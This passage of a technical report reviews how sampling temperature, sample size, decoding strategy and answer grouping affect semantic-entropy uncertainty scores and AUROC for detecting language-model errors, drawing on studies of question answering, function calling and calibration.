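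Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* that AUROC also behaves unlike accuracy when a test set combines several tasks. Suppose that on one task the right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1 and the wrong ones 0.3, while on another the right answers have scores of 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.7. Each task has an AUROC of 1. If the tasks are the same size, pooling them gives 0.75, because the wrong answers on the easier task score below the right answers on the harder one. Pooling scores from different temperatures or sample sizes can lower AUROC in the same way.

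### Why the best temperature depends on the model's confidence

The next table extends the two-answer example to four temperatures, with ten draws per question. It also adds a more confident model, whose less likely answer has probability 0.01 on questions it gets right and 0.1 on questions it gets wrong.

| Probability of the rarer answer at T = 1 | AUROC, T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
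| 0.01 if right, 0.1 if wrong | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 if right, 0.3 if wrong | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Exact entropies would give an AUROC of 1 in every cell, so any lower value comes from having only ten draws. At low temperature, the rarer answer almost disappears from the confident model's samples. At T = 0.5, the estimated entropy is zero for both questions in 88% of its wrong-right pairs. The less confident model's samples still differ often enough at T = 0.5. Raising its temperature pushes the answers to both kinds of question towards an even split, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart.

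So the best temperature for error detection can differ between models and tasks, even with the same formula and sample size. High temperatures also make a real model start to produce nonsense, which the example leaves out.

### Two sweeps with opposite results

Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at T = 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA. They explain this as a compromise, since raising the temperature makes the sampled answers more varied but less accurate.

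High temperatures also disrupted the grouping by meaning. At T = 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical combinations of words from the supporting passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the grouping decisions by hand and found that only 61% were correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. At that higher temperature, length-normalised predictive entropy, which needs no grouping, detected errors better than semantic entropy did. Some of the loss in error detection at high temperatures therefore came from the model that judges entailment.

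These results come from OPT models, the 2023 formula, and code that had bugs, so they are weak evidence that 0.5 is the best temperature for a current model.

Ye and colleagues ran a cleaner sweep in 2026 on function calling, where a model writes a command in a fixed format for another program, such as one to look up a record or transfer money. They tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They always graded the greedily decoded call, so the sampling temperature changed the uncertainty scores but not the graded answers. They put two calls in the same class if they had the same structure and contents, regardless of argument order.

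The table shows how the AUROC of semantic entropy changed relative to T = 1, with ten answers per request, averaged over the eight models.

| Requests | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function available, one call needed | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Several functions available, several calls needed | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| All four answerable tasks combined | −0.05 | +0.04 | 0 | −0.01 |
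| The same, plus requests that no available function can meet | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Here T = 0.5 was the worst setting on nearly every test set, and T = 1.5 was usually the best. The models' confidence probably explains the difference from the earlier result. Their average token probability was 0.97 on function calls, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The sampled answers also fell into fewer classes on function calls, with an average of 3.4 compared with 6.4.

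In one example, a model added an unwanted year to a call, and all the sampled calls had the same meaning as the wrong one, so the entropy was zero. A higher temperature makes samples more likely to disagree in such cases, as it does for the confident model in the calculated example.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changed the AUROC by at most 0.03 on every test set. The AUROC varied mostly at low temperatures, where samples from a confident model stop differing from one another.

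### Methods that change places

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, compared several methods at four temperatures, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their own method, Inv-Entropy, rewords each question nine times and draws five answers to each of the ten versions. It then measures how varied the questions are that could have led to a given answer. The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA and for SciQ, a set of science questions. (The caption in the paper labels both sets of results as TriviaQA, but the text and the matching figures elsewhere identify the second as SciQ.)

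| Method | TriviaQA, T = 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | SciQ, T = 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.548 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.773 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.578 | 0.625 | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Word overlap between answers | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.713 | 0.770 |
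| DegMat, a graph-based score | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.730 | 0.569 | 0.672 | 0.730 | 0.816 |
| LUQ, a score designed for long texts | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.748 | 0.817 | 0.565 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.772 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.827 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.795 |

At T = 0.3, asking the model to state its confidence detected errors better than semantic entropy on both TriviaQA and SciQ. At T = 1.4, semantic entropy was better by more than 0.15 on both. Inv-Entropy was the best of the six methods at the three lower temperatures, but at T = 1.4 LUQ beat it by 0.007 on TriviaQA and DegMat beat it by 0.021 on SciQ. Both leads are well within the standard deviations of about 0.04.

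Inv-Entropy's advantage over semantic entropy also shrank, from 0.291 to 0.078 on TriviaQA and from 0.219 to 0.022 on SciQ. On TriviaQA, about 70% of the drop came from semantic entropy improving at higher temperatures, and the rest from Inv-Entropy getting worse. On SciQ, the whole drop came from semantic entropy improving. Inv-Entropy probably did so well at T = 0.3 because it rewords the question, which adds variation even when sampling is nearly deterministic.

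This affects the paper's main comparison, where Inv-Entropy leads semantic entropy on TriviaQA by 0.209. In that comparison, the scores of all seven baseline methods are identical to their sweep scores at T = 0.3, the worst temperature for semantic entropy. The Inv-Entropy scores seem to come from T = 0.7, because its results elsewhere in the paper with the sweep's embedding model closely match the sweep's results at that temperature. When both methods are compared at T = 0.7 in the sweep, the lead is 0.116.

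Some methods were much less sensitive. A variant from the same paper, which uses the highest probability of any answer given its question, stayed between 0.832 and 0.856 on TriviaQA and between 0.760 and 0.796 on SciQ. Song and colleagues conclude that their methods are robust to decoding settings, and the sweep supports that conclusion for this variant.

Temperature's effect on measured spread doesn't explain all the variation in the table. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence, which doesn't measure spread, also changed by 0.117 on TriviaQA and 0.145 on SciQ. The answers being marked may have changed with temperature, and the test sets were probably small. Song and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each dataset, but many percentages elsewhere in the paper are exact multiples of 1/98, which suggests that they scored only about a hundred. Standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07 also fit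 a test set of that size.

Another baseline, kernel language entropy, had AUROCs far below chance, falling from 0.333 to 0.155 on TriviaQA as the temperature rose. Flipping the score's sign would give 0.667 and 0.845, which would beat Inv-Entropy at the higher temperature. A sign error is likely, since McCabe and colleagues found this method among the best.

Song and colleagues also propose judging a method by how often its score rises with temperature. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1.4, semantic entropy rose on 26% of the TriviaQA questions and Inv-Entropy on 93%. They take this as a sign that semantic entropy is too coarse, because its values cluster at a few points. That criticism is fair for a score computed from few answers, but the true semantic entropy need not rise with temperature, and it should stay near zero on questions where the model is certain. A test that treats any increase as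 better can therefore favour a score that changes with wording over one that correctly stays the same.

### How many answers are enough?

In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images, audio or video as well as text. Their UMPIRE score combines the spread of the answers' embeddings with the model's probabilities for those answers. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, the best method that used a single answer had an AUROC of 0.63. UMPIRE reached 0.85 with two answers and 0.87 with five.

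Lau and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why so few answers can be enough. It concerns two questions, one the model gets wrong and one it gets right, where the expected score of the first is higher by Δ. With k answers per question, the probability of ranking the two in the wrong order falls exponentially with kΔ², while the error in each score shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. The two questions can therefore be ranked correctly while both scores are still imprecise. The result applies only if the question the model gets wrong has the higher expected score, which is not the case when a model repeats the same mistake.

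The table combines these results with others from earlier in the report. The gains come from different methods and datasets, so only the general pattern is comparable.

| Study and score | Change in sample size | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues, discrete semantic entropy | 2 to 5 | +0.088 |
| Lau and colleagues, UMPIRE on VQAv2 | 2 to 5 | +0.02 |
| Pan and colleagues, plug-in entropy | 5 to 10 | +0.034 |
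| Ye and colleagues, semantic entropy | 5 to 10 | +0.02 to +0.05 |
| Ye and colleagues, semantic entropy | 10 to 30 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| Ye and colleagues, semantic entropy | 30 to 40 | none |
| Kuhn and colleagues, semantic entropy on CoQA | 10 to 20 | not significant |

Most of the improvement comes within the first ten answers. In the calculated example, going from ten to twenty answers still raised the AUROC by 0.08, but the true entropies in that example separated right from wrong answers perfectly. They don't in real data, because models give some wrong answers consistently and some right ones inconsistently. Sampling more answers can then bring the AUROC closer to that of the exact entropy, which is below 1.

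The number of answers sampled per question can also affect a comparison between methods. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised predictive entropy grew with the number of samples, which they attribute to semantic entropy's better handling of repeated meanings. A test with three answers per question could therefore show little difference between two methods that differ clearly with ten.

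### Decoding strategies other than ordinary sampling

The sampling method also affects error detection. Kuhn and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with a random version of beam search, which concentrates on the most probable continuations. Measured by word overlap, the beam search answers were about half as varied, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

Decoding also matters for methods that score a single answer from its token probabilities. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*Decoding Uncertainty*, 2025) compared up to nine decoding strategies without random sampling on question answering, summarisation, translation and programming. Their two scores were the negative log-probability of the whole output and the average entropy of its token distributions.

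Because a translation is not simply right or wrong, they measured performance with a prediction–rejection ratio instead of AUROC. To compute it, they discarded the most uncertain outputs first, tracked the average quality of the rest, and compared the resulting curve with that of a perfect ordering. The ratios below use the log-probability as the uncertainty score and are multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven combinations of task and quality measure.

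| Decoding strategy | Llama-3-8B (RLHF) | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 23.6 | 30.5 |
| Contrastive search, which discourages repetition | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Beam search | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| DoLa, which compares the model's layers to favour factual tokens | 19.7 | 30.8 |
| Contrastive decoding, which compares the model with a weaker one | −19.1 | not tested |

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty estimates on average, but its lead over greedy decoding is small, at 0.4 and 1.0 points for the two models here. For a third model, Llama-2-7B, the averages printed in the paper don't match the individual results. Recalculating them puts greedy decoding slightly ahead, at 24.6 to 24.5.

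Some of the other strategies cause much larger losses. On translation with Llama 3, with translations rated by a learned quality measure, greedy decoding scored 82 and beam search 48. Contrastive decoding scored −57, so the model's uncertainty was lower for worse translations. These strategies change the probabilities used to calculate the uncertainty score, so they can make that score less reliable even when the text is good.

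The ranking of strategies also depended on how the model was trained. Beam search did better in more cases on a version of Llama 3 trained only on example answers than on one also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hashimoto and colleagues did not systematically test semantic entropy and do not claim that their ranking would hold for it.

### Are the differences between methods larger than those between settings?

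A small lead of one method over another is often no larger than the effect of changing the settings. In the function-calling study, the AUROCs of semantic entropy and the best single-answer method differed by 0.02 on the four answerable tasks combined, before the single-answer score was adapted. Raising only the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 moved semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.09. In the UMPIRE paper, the average AUROC across eight datasets was 0.818 for UMPIRE and 0.807 for the next-best method. This 0.011 gap is smaller than the 0.02 that UMPIRE gained on VQAv2 from three additional answers. Lau and colleagues also list sampling temperature among the choices that affect UMPIRE's performance.

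Larger differences between methods are more likely to hold when the temperature changes, but even a lead of 0.1 can depend on the temperature. UMPIRE's average lead over length-normalised predictive entropy was 0.102, slightly more than the effect of temperature on the combined function-calling tasks. But on the simplest of those tasks, raising T from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.12. In the Inv-Entropy sweep, AUROC changed by 0.153 on one dataset and 0.225 on the other.

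A comparison that uses the same settings for every method can still be unfair if those settings suit one method better. Kuhn and colleagues noticed this problem in earlier work, which had measured predictive entropy at T = 1. Their own temperature sweep suggested that this setting made predictive entropy look weaker than it was.

### Is sampling worth the cost?

Single-answer methods are a useful comparison for semantic entropy because they need no sampling temperature and much less computation. Semantic entropy is always zero with only one answer, so it cannot match these methods when limited to the same amount of computation. Additional answers are worth sampling only if they improve error detection enough to justify the extra computation.

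Ye and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the negative log-probability of the greedy answer, summed over its tokens. They also tried a version that counts only tokens that affect the meaning of the function call, such as function names and argument values, and ignores required punctuation. The table's AUROCs for the adjusted settings are the default values plus the reported changes.

| Score | Additional answers | Answerable requests | Including unanswerable requests |
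|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the greedy answer | 0 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| The same, meaningful tokens only | 0 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy, T = 1 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, T = 1.5 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, T = 1 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

At higher temperatures, semantic entropy matched the baseline on answerable requests, but it still did worse when the test included requests that the model should have declined. This comparison favors semantic entropy, because the best temperature was chosen on the same requests used for testing. Generating greedy answers for all eight models took about 40 minutes, while generating ten samples per request took three hours.

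The evidence against sampling is weaker on the answerable requests than it appears from the averages. At the default settings, the median difference across the eight models favoured the single-answer score on all ten test sets, but it was statistically significant only on the two that included unanswerable requests.

Which score performs best also depends on the performance measure. Ye and colleagues calculated how much of the possible reduction in errors each score achieved when a system could reject up to 30% of the calls. On the answerable requests, semantic entropy at its default settings achieved 0.43 and the plain log-probability of a single answer achieved 0.40, although the log-probability had the higher AUROC. Counting only meaningful tokens raised the log-probability's result to 0.44. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one wrong and one right call, but the results of a system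 that rejects few calls depend mainly on how the score orders the most uncertain ones.

On VQAv2, by contrast, using two answers raised the AUROC by 0.22 over the best single-answer method. The kind of output may explain part of the difference. A function call has few acceptable wordings, so its probability is a fairly direct measure of the model's confidence in its meaning. An ordinary answer can have a low probability because the model could have worded it in many ways, and additional answers help to distinguish this from low confidence in the meaning.

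None of the semantic entropy sweeps described here used a current flagship model. The open models had at most 30 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old. Lau and colleagues did test long reasoning tasks, including a computer-science benchmark where outputs averaged 1,740 tokens, and UMPIRE with length normalisation still outperformed its baselines. If stronger models are also more confident, the function-calling results suggest that ten answers sampled at a low temperature will more often agree on a wrong answer. Sampling-based scores would then be less likely to outperform single-answer scores, unless sampling at a higher temperature still produced disagreement when the model was wrong.

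## At which temperature should uncertainty be measured?

Semantic entropy has a different true value at each temperature, so the right temperature depends on what the estimate is for. Researchers have proposed five answers: T = 1, a temperature fitted to make confidence match accuracy, the temperature at which users run the model, the temperature that best separates right from wrong answers, and a mixture of temperatures.

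### The distribution the model learned

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The training loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token at T = 1. Sampling at T = 1 therefore uses the same probabilities that training adjusted, and choosing this temperature requires no labelled data.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether these probabilities are also calibrated over meanings. They drew 50 answers per question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia, factual questions and two sets of maths problems, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated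 when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

Their explanation starts from a miscalibrated model. Suppose the largest class has a 70% share on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. Making that class less likely on all such questions would reduce the training loss. Pretraining should produce this simple improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token.

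A model that is calibrated at T = 1 is usually miscalibrated at other temperatures. In the five-class example, the most likely answer has a probability of 0.60 at T = 1. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model is calibrated. At T = 0.5, the same answer makes up 87% of the draws but is still right only 60% of the time.

The main objection to T = 1 is that most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining, which can worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. Fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same loss as pretraining, left calibration fairly good. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer, made it much worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction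 tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking, raised the error by another 2.7 points.

Step-by-step reasoning causes a different problem, even in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, on school maths problems, the most common final answer was nearly always right but often made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. The model cannot predict its distribution of final answers before working through the problem.

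### A temperature that makes confidence match accuracy

If further training mainly makes a model's distribution too sharp, a higher temperature might correct this. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) gives early evidence. A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated at T = 1, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks.

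The standard method, temperature scaling, picks the temperature that minimises the average log loss on a labelled calibration set, where the log loss is −ln p and p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, at this temperature, the average entropy of the model's predictions equals the average log loss. Suppose a model always gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9 but is right only 75% of the time. At T = 1, its entropy is 0.33 nats and its average log loss is 0.65. At T = 2, the probability falls to 0.75 and both quantities are 0.56, so the entropy reflects how often the model is wrong. The method fails if the model gets every calibration question right, because the best temperature is then zero.

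In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a temperature fitted on tokens also improves estimates of confidence in meanings. They tested instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Ministral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. For each combination of model and question set, they fitted one temperature on the reference answers to about 60,000 questions.

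Lamb and colleagues tried two losses. One was the standard −ln p for each reference token. The other was selective smoothing, from *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Selective smoothing keeps the standard loss where the model's top token is right and favours a more even distribution where it is wrong. Lamb and colleagues chose the final settings on 2,000 further questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then tested on another 2,000 questions with ten answers each.

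They compared the fitted temperature with fixed temperatures of 1.0 and 0.5. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where confidence is the share of answers in the largest class.

| Question set | Model | Fitted T | Error at fixed 1.0 / 0.5, as labelled | Error at fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 1.26 | 0.184 / 0.070 | 0.049 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 1.80 | 0.308 / 0.165 | 0.080 |
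| TriviaQA | Ministral | 1.18 | 0.175 / 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 2.00 | 0.356 / 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 2.41 | 0.487 / 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Natural Questions | Ministral | 1.70 | 0.300 / 0.087 | 0.055 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 1.38 | 0.047 / 0.042 | 0.049 |
| SQuAD | Qwen | 1.75 | 0.051 / 0.050 | 0.058 |
| SQuAD | Ministral | 1.09 | 0.060 / 0.081 | 0.104 |

The fitted temperature beat both fixed settings in five of the six tests without a supporting passage. On SQuAD, where the models were already well calibrated, it made calibration slightly worse.

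The labels on the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1, may be swapped. If raising the temperature towards 2 reduces overconfidence, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 should increase overconfidence, but the errors labelled 0.5 are mostly smaller than those labelled 1. The comparison with both settings together is therefore more reliable than the comparison with either one alone.

Error detection also improved at the fitted temperature, even on SQuAD. For Qwen, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.853 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.766 and 0.834 at the fixed settings. Its AUROC was 0.769 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.693 and 0.749, and 0.780 on SQuAD, compared with 0.569 and 0.666.

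These gains came from drawing new answers at the fitted temperature. Rescaling existing confidence scores has much less effect on ranking. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which fitted a temperature on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, describes AUROC as unaffected by rescaling. This is exactly true only for questions with two options, because with more options rescaling can change which of two questions has the higher top probability.

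The experiment by Lamb and colleagues does not separate the benefit of fitting the temperature from the benefit of using a higher one, because nearly all the fitted temperatures were above 1 and neither fixed setting was. A fixed T = 1.5 might have produced much of the improvement without any labelled data, as it did in the function-calling study.

A single temperature generally outperformed more flexible corrections. Xie and colleagues use a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues found that this method often reduced the training loss almost to zero but gave worse confidence estimates for meanings. They think the network fitted common filler words, which far outnumber the words that carry the answer.

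Changing the temperature cannot correct all miscalibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes models that put nearly all the probability on one answer token, with raw scores so far apart that the differences are mostly noise. A higher temperature would spread out the probability but would not show which answers are doubtful.

High temperatures can also make outputs invalid. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts and found that several models produced fewer valid outputs at T = 1.5. The fitted temperatures of up to 2.41 worked on short answers, with examples in the prompt to keep the format fixed. Longer answers might become invalid at those temperatures.

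### The temperature that users run

A person who asks a question once gets one draw from the distribution at the deployed settings. If a medical assistant names the wrong protein in 8% of its answers at those settings, sampling at the same settings estimates that error rate. Sampling at another temperature estimates the error rate at that temperature instead.

This choice often means using T = 1. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) used T = 1 partly because it is usually the default for models accessed through a company's interface.

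The objection to measuring uncertainty at the deployed settings is that consistency is weak evidence of correctness when the temperature is low. With greedy decoding, the system always gives the same answer to a question, so an entropy of zero accurately reflects its consistency but can't help identify wrong answers. Detecting errors in such a system with semantic entropy requires sampling answers at another temperature.

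### Marking one answer and sampling others

The standard recipe generates the graded answer at a much lower temperature than the samples used to measure uncertainty. Lamb and colleagues object that this mixes two different sets of model beliefs, under which different answers can be best.

In the earlier example with one wording for "no" and six for "yes", greedy decoding gives "no", but 60% of samples at T = 1 mean "yes". The entropy is the same whichever answer is graded, so it cannot show that most samples disagree with the greedy answer. If ten samples all agreed on one answer, the entropy would be zero even if the graded answer were different.

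*Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (2024) separated questions by whether any sampled answer entailed the greedy answer. Entropy-based scores were much worse at detecting errors on questions where no sampled answer did.

Lamb and colleagues instead take the marked answer from the largest class in the sample, so that the answer and the score come from the same distribution. For Qwen at the fitted temperature, this raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.849 to 0.853 on TriviaQA, from 0.758 to 0.769 on Natural Questions and from 0.707 to 0.780 on SQuAD, but at the setting labelled T = 1, the AUROC on SQuAD fell from 0.590 to 0.569.

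The results aren't quite comparable, because the two procedures grade different answers and so have different errors to detect. The new procedure is also lenient, because it picks up to four answers from the largest class and counts the result as correct if any of them matches the reference.

Their objection applies more strongly to calling the score the system's uncertainty than to using it to predict errors, because a predictor doesn't have to come from the same distribution as the thing it predicts. In the function-calling study, samples at T = 1.5 often best predicted errors in greedy answers. A score used this way should be treated as evidence about the greedy answer, not as a measure of how much the deployed system's output varies.

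Users can also score the marked answer directly, either by the share of samples that agree with it (only 40% in the "yes" and "no" example) or by its own log-probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) found that log-probability worked significantly better with the greedy answer than with an answer sampled at any of several temperatures.

### The temperature that best separates right from wrong

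The direct way to choose a temperature for catching errors is to try several on labelled questions and keep the one with the highest AUROC. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) studied how well a temperature chosen this way carries over to other models and questions in *Monte Carlo Temperature*. They tested Falcon-7B-Instruct, Falcon-40B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, the biomedical set BioASQ and the arithmetic set SVAMP. They used all of SVAMP, which is smaller, and 1,000 questions from each of the other sets. For each question, they drew five answers to compute the uncertainty score and one more at T = 0.1 to mark for correctness.

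No single temperature was best in every case. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP. On TriviaQA, the best temperature for Falcon-7B-Instruct was 1.0.

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) suggests one reason for such differences. It measured the average token entropy of a small Qwen model's reasoning on competition maths problems. On easy and medium questions, entropy rose much faster with temperature when the reasoning led to a wrong answer than when it led to a correct one, although correct reasoning had the higher entropy at low temperatures. On hard questions, correct reasoning did not reliably have low entropy. The best temperature for measuring uncertainty may therefore depend on the difficulty of the questions.

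The main objection to tuning is that it requires labelled questions similar to those the system will face. If the labelled set is small, a temperature can also score best by chance. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compares accuracy when entropy falls at every step of the reasoning with accuracy when it does not. With 300 questions, the gap was 23.1 percentage points at T = 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. Each gap has a standard error of about six points, so this irregular pattern is weak evidence that 0.3 is the best setting.

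The range of temperatures searched also matters. Cecere and colleagues tried only temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. Song and colleagues found that semantic entropy kept improving up to 1.4, so a search that stops at 1.0 may miss the best temperature.

### A mixture of temperatures

Cecere and colleagues propose drawing each answer to a question at a different temperature, which avoids having to choose a single one. Their method, Monte Carlo Temperature, picks temperatures at random without repetition from a list of evenly spaced values. With five answers and five values, it always uses each of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0 once.

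They compared the mixture with the best fixed temperature for each test, chosen using the test questions themselves. They also included two alternatives that need no tuning on the new task: the temperature with the best average result on other models and question sets, and a random choice from the five values. The table shows the percentage by which each fell short of the best temperature's AUROC. The last row gives the paper's overall averages, and the other rows average its individual results for each score.

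| Score | Mixture | Best average temperature | Random temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| White-box semantic entropy | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Number of meaning classes | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Predictive entropy | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| P(True) | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| All 68 tests | 3.77 | 5.34 | 5.85 |

The mixture came closest to the best temperature for the four scores that measure spread. For P(True), which is obtained by prompting the model to judge an answer, the mixture did worse than a randomly chosen temperature.

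The differences in AUROC are small. For white-box semantic entropy, the average over twelve combinations of model and question set was 0.764 at the best temperature, 0.740 for the mixture, 0.724 for the best average temperature and 0.711 for a random one. About two-thirds of the mixture's lead over the best average temperature comes from one combination, Falcon-40B on SVAMP, where the mixture's AUROC was 0.781 and the best average temperature's was 0.654. Without that combination, the lead falls from 0.016 to 0.006.

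Cecere and colleagues report that the mixture was statistically on a par with the best temperature, though it scored lower in 55 of the 68 tests. Some of that gap arises because the best temperature was picked by taking the highest of several noisy AUROCs on the test questions, which makes it look better than it is. The random baseline is easy to beat because one time in five it uses T = 0.1, where answers rarely differ.

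Over many samples, the share of each meaning class in the mixture approaches its average probability across the five temperatures. In the five-class example, these averages are 0.82, 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. Their entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the 0.68 nats at T = 0.6. All five answers in a sample agree 34% of the time, the same as at T = 0.6, compared with 8% at T = 1.

The single temperature equivalent to the mixture differs between questions, which may help explain why the mixture is robust. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers. If their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture gives the rarer answer the same probability as T = 0.51. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the equivalent temperature is 0.66, and for 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.77. The mixture acts like a higher temperature when the model is more confident, which is when low temperatures hide the most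 disagreement.

One objection to the mixture is that nobody runs a system that samples from it, so its entropy doesn't describe any real system's output. The entropy also depends on the list of temperatures, so extending the list to 1.5 would change the target. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all distributions with a given entropy, tempering gives the one closest to the original. The mixture is generally not a tempered distribution, so it distorts the probabilities for a single token more than tempering to the same entropy would. For white-box scores, the user must also decide which temperature's probabilities to use.

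The evidence for the mixture also comes from older models, from 2023 and 2024, the largest of which has 40 billion parameters. Newer, more confident models might need temperatures above 1, which the tested mixture does not include.

### Which temperature for which purpose?

T = 1 without truncation is the best choice for describing a base model, because it reflects what the model learned and is often calibrated for short answers. For a deployed system, the right settings are those its users get, including any truncation. A fitted temperature is appropriate when readers will interpret the score as the probability that an answer is right, but the score then describes a recalibrated version of the model.

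Describing uncertainty also requires more samples than ranking by uncertainty. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, the average semantic entropy of GPT-4o's programs at T = 1 rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty.

To predict a deployed system's errors, a developer should mark answers generated at the deployed settings, but can draw the samples at whatever temperature predicts those errors best. With several hundred or more labelled questions from the same task, the developer can choose that temperature on one part of the data and check it on the rest. The search should include temperatures above 1. Without labels, sampling at a mixture of temperatures is a reasonable hedge for scores that measure spread, but its measured advantage over a sensible fixed temperature is small.

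Comparing methods at a single shared temperature can favour some of them. A better test is to choose a temperature for each method from the same range, using the same labelled questions, and then compare the methods on new questions. If there are too few labels for that, reporting each method's results across the whole range at least shows whether the best method depends on the temperature.

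## Which other choices move the number, and which are hidden from the user?

Two researchers who draw the same number of answers from the same model at the same temperature can still report different entropies, because their programs may group the answers differently or use different formulas under the same name. Users of commercial models have less control over sampling, because several recent models ignore or reject a temperature setting and reasoning models sample a long text before they write the answer.

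### When do two answers mean the same thing?

The number of meaning classes depends on the program that groups the answers. Some programs use an entailment model, while others compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and group answers whose embeddings lie within a chosen distance of each other. A small distance splits paraphrases into separate classes, while a large one merges different answers.

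McCabe and colleagues compared both approaches with human judgement. GPT-4o-mini answered each POTATO question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table covers the questions with more than one meaning class. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the program and the person agreed. Normalised mutual information measures, from 0 to 1, how well the program's classes predict the person's.

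| Grouping method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, judged by a DeBERTa model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

At a distance of 0.15, the program probably merged most answers into one class, which would also push the entropy towards zero. Entailment models need no distance setting, but both disagreed with the person on about 15% of pairs.

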